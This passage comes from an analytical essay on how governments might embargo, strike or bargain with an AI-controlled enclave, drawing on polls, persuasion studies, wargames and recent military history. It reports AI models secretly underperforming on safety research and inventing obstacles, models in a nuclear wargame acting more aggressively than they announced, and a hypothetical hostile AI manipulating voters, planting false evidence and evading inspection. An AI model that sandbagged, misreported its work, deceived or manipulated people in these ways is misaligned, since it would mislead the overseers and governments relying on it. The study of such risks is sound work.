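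### Would voters support an attack?

Pollsters do not seem to have asked people whether they would support using force against an AI's facilities. More general polls show that Americans tend to dislike AI. Futurism's *You're Gonna Be Unpopular* reported a March 2026 poll in which AI had a net favourability of minus 20 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reported that 61 percent of American adults opposed new data centres in their area, 12 points more than earlier in the year. But people who oppose a data centre near their homes may not care about one abroad, or may not think it worth a war.

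Public opinion also depends on what other countries are doing. Gallup found that 39 percent of Americans supported developing autonomous AI weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had built such weapons first, 53 percent were in favour.

Research on preventive strikes is more directly useful. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in Britain and the United States whether they would support bombing the nuclear sites of a country that was developing nuclear weapons. In both countries, support was more than ten percentage points lower when the target was described as a democracy. Most of the difference was explained by people finding a democracy less threatening and thinking it more immoral to attack one. Their expectations about the strike's drawbacks and chances of success explained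 little.

This suggests that an enclave would do well to argue that it was peaceful and that attacking it would be wrong. Boasting about its missiles would help it less, at least with voters. If it had human residents, it would also have a good reason to hold elections.

### Appeals to AI rights

Some people might oppose an attack for the AI's own sake. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey of American adults, about one in five thought some existing AI was sentient (able to feel). Thirty-eight percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69 percent wanted to ban creating it.

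A few people have already acted on the belief that an AI is sentient. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing the company's LaMDA chatbot, concluded that it was sentient, published his conversations with it and helped it find a lawyer. Google rejected his conclusion and fired him. LaMDA was far less capable than today's systems, and nobody had designed it to recruit a defender inside the company. People can also defend an AI because they are attached to it, without believing that it has rights. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

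Even if the enclave's AIs had rights, they would not be immune from attack. Human soldiers have a right to life, and states may still fight them in self-defence. But the coalition would need a stronger case, because destroying a server hall might kill a very large number of minds. Switching the machines off and storing the AIs' weights would be easier to justify, though somebody could then restart the AIs.

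A hostile AI would have reason to claim rights whether or not it could feel anything, so the claim alone would be poor evidence that it could. But voters who cared whether the AI had feelings would have little other evidence, and the coalition would struggle to prove that it had none.

### How persuasive AI is

The strongest evidence that AI can out-argue people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 text conversations. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. Conversations with a persuader typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

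The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence above the control group, and the AI by about 21 pence.

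The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, but false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also nearly as likely to think a truthful partner had made things up as to think an untruthful one had. A coalition with accurate intelligence could therefore lose an argument to an enclave that invented facts, unless someone voters already trusted exposed the false claims.

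Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes earlier experiments around elections, in which about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. An enclave would therefore gain most by concentrating its persuasion just before a vote whose date it knew. A long embargo would give it many chances to try again, but researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

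### The case that persuasion is overrated

If AI is this persuasive, its influence should be visible in elections and foreign propaganda by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of it outside studies. The lack of evidence isn't conclusive, since a successful covert campaign might leave few traces, but a large field experiment published eight days later supports his argument.

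In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

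The open conversation came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade. The difference is still enormous, and it suggests that the hard part is getting people to have the argument at all. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to do so. An enclave would have one advantage over the covert chatbot, because a looming war would come up in conversation much more often than an economic policy.

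Reach matters because most voters might never talk to the enclave. Suppose 52 percent of a country's voters support an embargo, and a conversation with the AI lowers support by 10 points among those who have one. If a tenth of voters have one, support falls only to 51 percent. To push support below half, the enclave would need to talk to more than a fifth of the electorate before the effect wore off.

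Voters might also discount anything that came from a known enemy, but learning that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make people more resistant to it. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 points whether the arguments were labelled as the work of an AI, labelled as the work of a human expert or not labelled at all, even though over 90 percent of those who saw a label believed it. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that when people thought an AI was presenting an opposing view, they were more open to it and felt less animosity towards the other side.

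Warning people that a chatbot may be set up to persuade them can reduce its influence. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that developers or users can instruct chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that a chatbot may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings like this cut the chatbot's effect on opinions by about half. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear further difference.

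These participants had no reason to fear the chatbot. An AI that had already killed people would presumably meet far more resistance, so the effect might well shrink by much more than half for an openly hostile enclave. This kind of doubt about motives would hurt a quiet enclave more than help it, but only if governments could agree on what to warn people about.

The enclave could also let others speak for it. Companies that sold to it would lobby on its behalf for their own reasons, and patients who relied on its drugs would give sincere interviews. Warning the public about hostile propaganda would do little to counter patients who were frightened and telling the truth.

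Coalition governments would also have persuasive AI, along with broadcasters, diplomats and some control over which foreign services their citizens could use. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues heard from one persuader at a time, so the results don't show what happens when a rival responds. Competing messages might largely cancel each other out. But if they left voters confused, the enclave would probably benefit, since confused voters are unlikely to demand a war.

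### The small number of people who decide

In many countries a strike needs no public vote, and leaders can ignore or get round public opinion. After a chemical attack in Syria in August 2013, the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support military action and lost by 285 votes to 272. Many members had the false claims about Iraq's weapons in mind. President Obama then asked Congress to approve strikes, although a Pew poll found that only 29 percent of Americans favoured them and 48 percent opposed them. He called off the vote when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. In April 2018, after another chemical attack, Britain joined American and French strikes without asking Parliament first.

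The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues in *The Insiders' Game* (2024) that even democratic leaders worry less about voters than about a small group of legislators, generals and senior officials, whose support they must bargain for. If she is right, an enclave that won over much of the public might still fail to prevent a strike. Public opinion would affect an embargo more, because an embargo lasts longer and voters feel its economic effects.

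A small group of decision-makers is harder to reach than the public, but persuading them has a larger effect. In October 1990, a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl who gave only her first name, Nayirah, told members of the US Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die. Several senators repeated the story before the Senate authorised war against Iraq in January 1991 by 52 votes to 47. A year later, the public learned that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington and an American public relations firm had helped prepare her testimony. Kuwait's government had paid for the campaign through a citizens' group. Investigators later found no good evidence for the story.

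Nobody can show that the testimony changed a vote, and many senators had other reasons to support the war. But three switched votes would have defeated the resolution, and Turkey's parliament fell three votes short of admitting American troops in 2003. If an enclave had a 5 percent chance of persuading each of 60 undecided legislators, it would persuade three on average.

An AI-controlled enclave probably couldn't persuade ministers with a chatbot. Ministers don't spend 14 minutes arguing with strangers online, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders had no existing relationship with the people they talked to. The enclave would more likely work through a minister's donors, former colleagues and junior staff. Lemoine's case suggests that some staff might help with very little encouragement.

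### AI models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Leaders would also negotiate with the enclave directly and would have to decide how much of what it said to believe. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, studied how AI models behave in a similar position in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

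On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used its honesty strategically. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. At the middle level, which included limited nuclear use, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see this pattern in their record of the game but didn't adjust to it.

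GPT-5.2 was more restrained and lost every open-ended game it played against another model. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of those, it held back for most of the game, then ordered a large nuclear attack shortly before the deadline. A simulated accident turned the attack into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional attack.

The models also bargained badly. They never chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing, and they backed down after only about a quarter of their opponents' nuclear threats and attacks.

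An enclave that behaved like Claude would keep its small promises until it had a reason to break a large one, so a record of honest trade or a year of peace would be weak evidence of its intentions. GPT-5.2's results suggest that an ultimatum might be especially dangerous, because the AI could seem passive until the deadline was near.

These lessons are tentative. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and the instructions pushed the players towards risk, for example by telling one that "this opportunity may not come again". The deadlines also came with different stories, so he could not fully separate the effects of time pressure and plot. Every game had only two players, which leaves out the allies, parliaments and trading partners that a coalition would have to manage. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that he ran everything in English, and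 cites earlier work in which models' answers changed significantly with the scenario. The models were playing characters in a game that rewarded winning, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a misaligned AI would do for its own ends. The games do show that models released by early 2026 could mislead an opponent without being told to.

### When the adviser is an AI

Governments would probably use AI to read intelligence, estimate the enclave's strength and draft plans. An enclave could corrupt this advice by selling governments the advisory service, breaking into someone else's, or filling the internet with false material for the adviser to find. If the enclave's AI had escaped from a company whose models governments already used, the adviser might also have the same training and some of the same unwanted tendencies.

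A second opinion from an AI system would be much less valuable if that system shared an origin with the first. Suppose a government consults five AI systems, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly calling the enclave harmless. All five will be wrong one time in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they are versions of one model and always make the same mistakes. Allied governments might be reassured that their AI advisers agree without realising that they had all consulted the same system.

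An adviser could also do poor work without any contact with the enclave. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes underperformed on AI safety research without telling the user. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the report in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Staff had noticed Astra abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project, on measuring sabotage by AI, made no progress for days until a researcher switched to another model.

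OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the tasks in each pair differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items on the safety version and 16 percent on the other. The gap was still 5 points without the cases in which Astra openly refused, but it fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI removed every case in which the model's written reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt.

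Planning an attack on an enclave could raise similar doubts, because it would involve hacking, deception and possibly killing people. An adviser that quietly did 40 percent less of the work might fail to identify the one part the enclave couldn't make for itself, and the planners would not know its search was incomplete.

This falls far short of collusion. Astra wasn't helping another AI, and OpenAI found no evidence that it was strategically obstructing safety research. The company thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, partly because telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, but it can't rule out motives that didn't appear in the written reasoning. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap, so a government using both might have noticed the problem. In everyday use by OpenAI employees, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to secretly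 withhold help in only 0.25 percent of safety requests, though the company considers this a minimum.

AI advice could also be too aggressive. Payne's models tended to escalate rather than make even a symbolic concession, and an adviser that did the same might push a government into a strike when an embargo would have worked. In *AI as Strategist* (2026), Michael Mazarr of RAND worries that leaders could let AI run their strategy and then be afraid to take back control because events are moving too fast. He bases this partly on his own trials with three chatbots, which he calls anecdotal.

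Governments could check their AI advisers with a version of OpenAI's method. They could give an AI the same intelligence file twice, once describing the site as AI-controlled and once as a hostile state's project, and compare how much work it did and what it recommended. Some difference would be reasonable, since a state can be deterred in ways that an AI perhaps cannot. But the estimates of how many turbines the site had, or how long its spare parts would last, should be the same. It would also help to use models from unrelated developers and to keep enough human analysts to redo the most important calculations by hand.

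## Strikes by one state or a few

A state that could destroy the enclave by itself wouldn't have to win over foreign parliaments, outbid the AI for hesitant partners or stop other countries' smugglers. A strike is close to a best-shot good, meaning that one successful attack would protect everyone. But very few states could carry one out without help, and governments that have considered similar attacks have often decided against them.

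### What a lone attacker would need

The attacker would need weapons that can reach the target. In June 2025 Israel controlled the air over Iran but had no bomb that could penetrate the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*. The United States bombed the plant instead. An AI that expected an attack might bury its machines, although *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that an underground data centre can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

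The attacker would also have to know what to hit. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, some nuclear sites survived partly because the Americans didn't know about them, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Everyone might know where an enclave was without knowing where it kept its spare chips, its backup power or copies of the AI.

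Retaliation might be the hardest part of a strike for a state to face alone. By 23 March 2026, less than a month into its war with the United States and Israel, Iran had attacked 12 countries and fired more than 3,500 ballistic missiles and drones, according to a statement to British MPs that Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces.

Israel has one of the world's strongest air forces, but it has hesitated to face Iran's response without American help. *Behind Israel’s halted Iran strike* (Eichner, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Israel had dozens of jets ready for a much wider attack, but kept them on the ground after President Trump warned Prime Minister Netanyahu that Israel would stand alone if it escalated. Something similar may have happened around the start of December. The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week after US objected* cites officials from two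 Middle Eastern countries, one of whom said Netanyahu had offered to strike alone but wanted American help against any counterattack. Netanyahu's office denied the story.

One attack might not be enough. Suppose a strike destroys 80 percent of the enclave's computers and the AI can double the number it has left every six months. The enclave would be back to its old size in about 14 months. The attacker would have to keep striking, which would be much easier from a nearby base.

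Drone Wars' *Use of Fairford for Strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing by a British campaign group, explains that American bombers can reach the Middle East faster from Fairford in England than from North America, which allows more intense bombing. Eighteen arrived at the base between 6 and 13 March. Britain's condition was that they fly only defensive missions, but Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubted that this could hold during a war. Iran fired two missiles towards Diego Garcia, another British base that the United States had asked to use, but neither got close.

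An attacker can usually work around one reluctant partner. When Spain closed its airspace, bombers flying from Missouri used the international airspace over the Strait of Gibraltar, according to Kurdistan24's *Spain Denies U.S. Access to Airspace and Military Bases for Iran Operations*. If Germany and Britain had also refused to help, sustained bombing would have been considerably harder.

A single raid can go ahead despite more refusals. In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya after an attack on a Berlin nightclub killed American servicemen. Britain let it use bases in England, but France, Germany, Italy and Spain refused to help because they feared reprisals, according to the American Air Museum's *Operation El Dorado Canyon*. The aircraft therefore flew around France and Spain, a round trip of 6,400 miles that took 13 hours. Each needed eight to 12 refuelings in the air, and Air &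 Space Forces Magazine's *El Dorado Canyon* describes great strain on crews and equipment used to flights of about two hours.

Eighteen F-111 bombers continued to Libya, but because of malfunctions and strict rules about when to fire, only 11 dropped their bombs. One crashed into the sea, killing both crew members. U.S. Air Forces in Europe's *Operation Eldorado Canyon 40th anniversary* calls the raid a success and says Libyan-sponsored terrorism fell in the following months. But in December 1988 a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, and a court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer. The United States was therefore able to carry out one night of bombing despite a long detour, but the raid did not permanently stop Libya from retaliating.

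An attacker might also need its rivals to stay out. During border fighting with China in 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The Americans made their disapproval clear and no attack followed, though the Soviets had other reasons for caution. A state planning to bomb an enclave would probably want to ask its rivals similar questions, even if it didn't want help.

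### How the enclave's location would affect the decision

An enclave in a weak state would be the easiest to attack, if that state had no powerful protector. The host could do little in return, so the attacker would mainly have to worry about the AI. But a government that risks little by attacking also has less reason to check its evidence carefully.

A government would find it much harder to attack an ally's territory. Fuhrmann considers it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s to delay Britain's bomb. A government would first offer an ally intelligence and troops, or threaten to stop protecting it. These methods might work better than bombing anyway, since the host's engineers could show foreign troops which cables to cut. But the government would lose time if the host kept promising to act and didn't.

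If the host had nuclear weapons, the attacker would have to consider the risk of nuclear war. The distant state in the earlier example puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent, so it expects to lose 200 units by doing nothing and 50 by acting. Suppose it would lose 1,000 units in a war with the host, as many as in the disaster. Even if the strike were certain to destroy the enclave, the state should hold back if it saw more than a 15 percent chance of such a war. If the strike had only a 50 percent chance of working, the limit would be 5 percent.

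Nuclear weapons don't deter every attack. In May 2025 India bombed what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan, Pakistan retaliated, and the two nuclear powers stopped fighting after four days. But India was attacking groups it had fought for decades, and Pakistan could absorb the damage. A large strike on power stations and factories might look to the host state like the start of a full-scale war.

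If the enclave were inside the United States or China, other states would probably have to rely on the home government to deal with it. That government wouldn't need foreign bases, and could send police or switch off the power before using bombers. It might still hesitate to destroy its own industry or fight in its own cities. In 2017 the Philippine army took five months to recapture Marawi from militants linked to Islamic State, and the fighting left much of the city centre in ruins. The home government might also fear that its rivals would take advantage if it admitted it had lost control.

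### How often states have attacked and held back

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Some Americans wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a critic of war, favoured threatening the Soviet Union to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons. President Truman never attacked the Soviet Union, and in September 1950 he publicly rejected preventive war as a weapon of dictators.

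Truman also had practical reasons for restraint. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. And in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953.

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks by states since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons, most of them during wars already under way. He describes two surprise attacks outside such wars, both by Israel. In 1981 it destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. In 2007 it destroyed a reactor that North Korea was helping Syria build. Each country had one main facility whose loss would set back the whole programme. A young enclave with a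 single power station might be vulnerable in the same way.

Neither attack led to a war. Few leaders condemned the raid on Syria, and Israel didn't publicly admit it until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate. The effects of the Iraq raid are more disputed. France had supplied Osirak for civilian use, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were monitoring it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a more determined and secret effort to build a bomb.

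Governments have also dropped a good many plans. These are some of the cases that Fuhrmann describes, with what happened instead:

| Would-be attacker | Target | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | Officials thought the military cost too high, and China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | Israel attacked first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force |
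| Soviet Union | China | 1969 | The two governments opened talks |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | The United States declined to help |
| Libya | Israel | 1981 | Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | India called off an approved raid, and officials feared international condemnation |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | A deal temporarily limited the nuclear programme |

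The true number of abandoned plans is probably higher, since governments have little reason to publish them. But armed forces prepare for many things that never happen, so a plan doesn't prove that a leader nearly carried it out.

Several of these would-be attackers looked for a partner, and so did Israel. In 1977 it proposed to Iran a joint attack on Iraq's reactor, and in 2007 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's. Bush thought the mission would be easy but that attacking without warning or a public justification "would create severe blowback". Israel attacked alone after both refusals, whereas Libya and the Soviet Union did not. A government that fears for its survival may therefore act after others decline, but there are only a handful of cases, and two of them involve Israel.

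Statistical research supports the idea that fear matters most. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear programme. It found that states were more likely to do so when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic and when the two states' foreign policies differed sharply. In 2020 other researchers repeated the calculation with the original data and got the same estimate for past violent conflict, but this did not test the explanation for the result.

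Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation deterred states less than others had argued. This seems to conflict with the reasons officials gave for not attacking China and Pakistan. One possible explanation is that the study's data include serious plans as well as attacks. Fear of the consequences may not stop a government from drawing up a plan, but it may still stop it from carrying the plan out.

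A new enclave would have no history of war with anyone. Outsiders might find it as unpredictable as a dictatorship, but they would probably judge it partly by its host country. Israel didn't attack Algeria's nuclear facilities, for example, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. A state might therefore bomb an enclave in an enemy's territory while tolerating an equally dangerous one in a friendlier country.

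China, Pakistan and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war, so the decision not to strike them looks fairly wise in hindsight. Restraint might be less wise towards an AI whose motives nobody understood and which might not fear destruction as human leaders do.

### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's nuclear programme was a harder target than Iraq's or Syria's because Iran had spread it over several sites. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities and scientists, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Before the 12-day war, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, according to The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran’s nuclear capability* (2026). By these estimates, attacks by two of the world's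 most capable air forces delayed a bomb by roughly six months.

The agencies' estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of a second and much larger war. That campaign concentrated on conventional military targets, although Israel hit several important nuclear facilities. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, judged the results more favourably, finding that the attacks had badly damaged Iran's ability to turn nuclear material into a weapon (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*).

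The main uncertainty is over roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025, but Iran then shut them out of the bombed sites. On 27 February 2026, the day before the second war began, the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that the IAEA could not say where the uranium was or whether Iran had stopped enriching. The agency still didn't know in November, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

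Copies of an AI would be even easier to hide than uranium. An attacker that destroyed the enclave's factories but missed a copy might gain some time but lose its best means of seeing what remained. Iran also complains that both attacks followed IAEA findings, and accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as a pretext for bombing. A future host might refuse inspections of an enclave for fear that they would be used the same way.

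Politically, the second war has gone much worse for the attackers than they expected. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Trump expected victory in four to six weeks. The two sides agreed to a truce in April and signed a memorandum in June, but they have kept exchanging strikes. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that on 4 December Iran's top security official said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until seven Iranian conditions were met. Oil still cost over 30 percent more than before the war. Opposition to the war also helped the Democrats defeat Trump's party in the November elections.

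Experts disagree about whether the region is safer. In Cook, Hoffman and Ewers' *The Iran War at Six Months* (2026), Steven Cook calls the results a strategic defeat for Washington unless it can reverse them, and says Iran has more reason than ever to build a bomb. Ed Husain argues that a weakened Iran has made the Arabian Peninsula safer and that Iran's attacks have driven several Gulf states closer to the United States.

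Cook's point about motives might not apply to an enclave that was already hostile, since an attack could hardly make it more determined to take over, but it would apply to an AI that wanted only to be left alone. The more general lesson is that the attackers could choose when to start the war but couldn't end it on their own terms.

### Proposals to attack data centres

The best-known proposal to use force against AI came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if people build it with anything like current methods. In TIME in March 2023, he called for a worldwide ban on large training runs. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought this was worth some risk of nuclear war.

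Many readers took Yudkowsky's proposal as a call for violence. He replied that he meant governments enforcing an international agreement, not private attacks. The harder problem is that a country that didn't share his fears would see a strike as foreigners bombing its industry. The proposal also assumes that the main powers have already agreed on a ban, so it still requires a coalition.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tries to dominate the world with AI, or risks losing control of its AI, should expect a rival to sabotage the project. If governments understand this, they may not start such projects.

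The sabotage could escalate in stages. A rival might start with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. The last stage would be wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to make these stages clear to each other, allow inspections and build large data centres far from cities.

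Critics doubt that governments could see enough to make this work. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM assumes. A government might miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one. Nuclear deterrence usually requires a state to notice an attack, which is easier than judging how capable a rival's AI program has become.

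Others disagree about whether governments would want to attack. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks the risk of war is serious because a country with superintelligence might become too strong for anyone to hold it to its promises. Readers replied that governments would probably doubt this, and might see even very advanced AI mostly as a harmless commercial product. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build human-level AI, but think carefully designed deterrence might help prevent the race.

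Both Yudkowsky's proposal and MAIM concern projects that people control. If an AI already controlled the site, the early stages of sabotage would be less useful. Spies could not read employees' messages or blackmail an engineer if there were hardly any employees, and the AI might be better at computer security than its attackers. Corrupting a training run would also achieve less once a dangerous AI was operating. Attackers might therefore have to consider bombing much earlier.

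Deterrence would also work differently against an enclave. MAIM is meant to persuade a government, which has cities, an economy and a future to protect, that starting a dangerous project isn't worth the risk. An enclave might value little except its computers, and once it had copies abroad, it might not fear losing those either. The threat of a strike could still discourage governments from hosting an enclave.

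An AI-controlled site would in some respects be a better target than a rival government's most important project. Bombing the project would be an attack on that government, whereas a host government that had lost control of a site might quietly welcome its destruction. The attacker would also have a clearer reason to act than suspicion about a rival's research, provided it had correctly identified who was in charge.

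### Attacking the wrong target

In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. Officials said the factory was linked to nerve gas production, based largely on a soil sample taken nearby. They never produced convincing public evidence, and the factory had made a large share of Sudan's medicines. Sudan was too weak to retaliate. A quiet enclave that exported medicines might look just as suspicious, whether or not it was dangerous.

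A mistake involving a stronger country could be much worse. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency and had used faulty maps. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but the United States apologised and later paid compensation, and the dispute did not become a war. If American missiles hit a large Chinese-owned data centre because officials wrongly thought a rogue AI was running it, Beijing might not believe the attack was a mistake.

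The danger grows with the number of governments that could attack on their own judgement. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016: if any one member of a group can act for everyone, the most mistaken member may decide the outcome. Suppose five states could each destroy a site. Each has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless one for a hostile one and a 60 percent chance of recognising a hostile one. If they judge independently, the results depend on how many must agree before anyone attacks:

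| States that must agree | Chance of attacking a harmless site | Chance of attacking a hostile site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 99% |
| 2 | 2% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 68% |

In this example, requiring a second state to agree prevents most of the mistaken attacks but few of the justified ones. In practice, the second state's judgment would be less useful if both governments relied on the same spies or AI system, and a government that feared for its survival might not wait for it. But one ally with its own satellites and informants could check the evidence in secret, even if it were unwilling to join the attack.

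The volunteer's dilemma described earlier creates the opposite risk, that each capable state will leave a necessary attack to another. Which risk is greater would depend largely on the target. Governments would be more likely to attack hastily if the host were poor and isolated, and would probably wait too long if it were a nuclear power.

An AI might also try to cause a mistaken attack. It could plant evidence that a rival's data centre was under hostile control, or copy its own network traffic there, in the hope that its enemies would fight each other. Before bombing the site, governments could reduce this danger by running the shutdown test described earlier. If that was impossible, the attacker could at least tell other nuclear powers that missiles were on their way and where they would land. It would have to do so late enough that the AI couldn't use the warning.

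## Delay, shifting power and the alternative of a settlement

Governments unsure about an embargo or a strike can put off the decision, and the enclave can give them a reason to wait. It might offer to stay inside its borders, sell its medicines and admit inspectors as long as nobody attacks it. Whether a coalition should accept depends largely on how fast the enclave is growing and whether the AI would still have a reason to keep its word once it was stronger.

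### Why a deal usually beats a war

War damages both sides, so they should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops them from reaching one.

Suppose the coalition and the enclave are in dispute over land, energy and minerals worth 100. In a war, the coalition would have a 70 percent chance of winning everything, but the fighting would destroy 20 of the 100. On average the coalition would end up with 70 percent of 80, which is 56, and the enclave with 24. A settlement would avoid the loss of 20, so any division that gives the coalition between 56 and 76 would leave both sides better off than a war.

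Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is that each side knows more about its own strength than its opponent does, and has reason to mislead that opponent. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew their army was better than Russia believed, but they couldn't prove it without revealing how they planned to win, so Russia refused to compromise and Japan attacked. Goldstein expects this problem to be worse with AI, because nobody has ever fought an AI and multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war.

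The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it. This can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other.

Some disputes also look impossible to compromise on. A coalition might feel that a hostile AI either exists or doesn't, with nothing in between to agree on. Robert Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the two sides could still draw lots instead of fighting, with the same odds of winning as in a war. They don't do this because the loser would refuse to accept the result, so this too is a commitment problem.

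### How growth can ruin a deal

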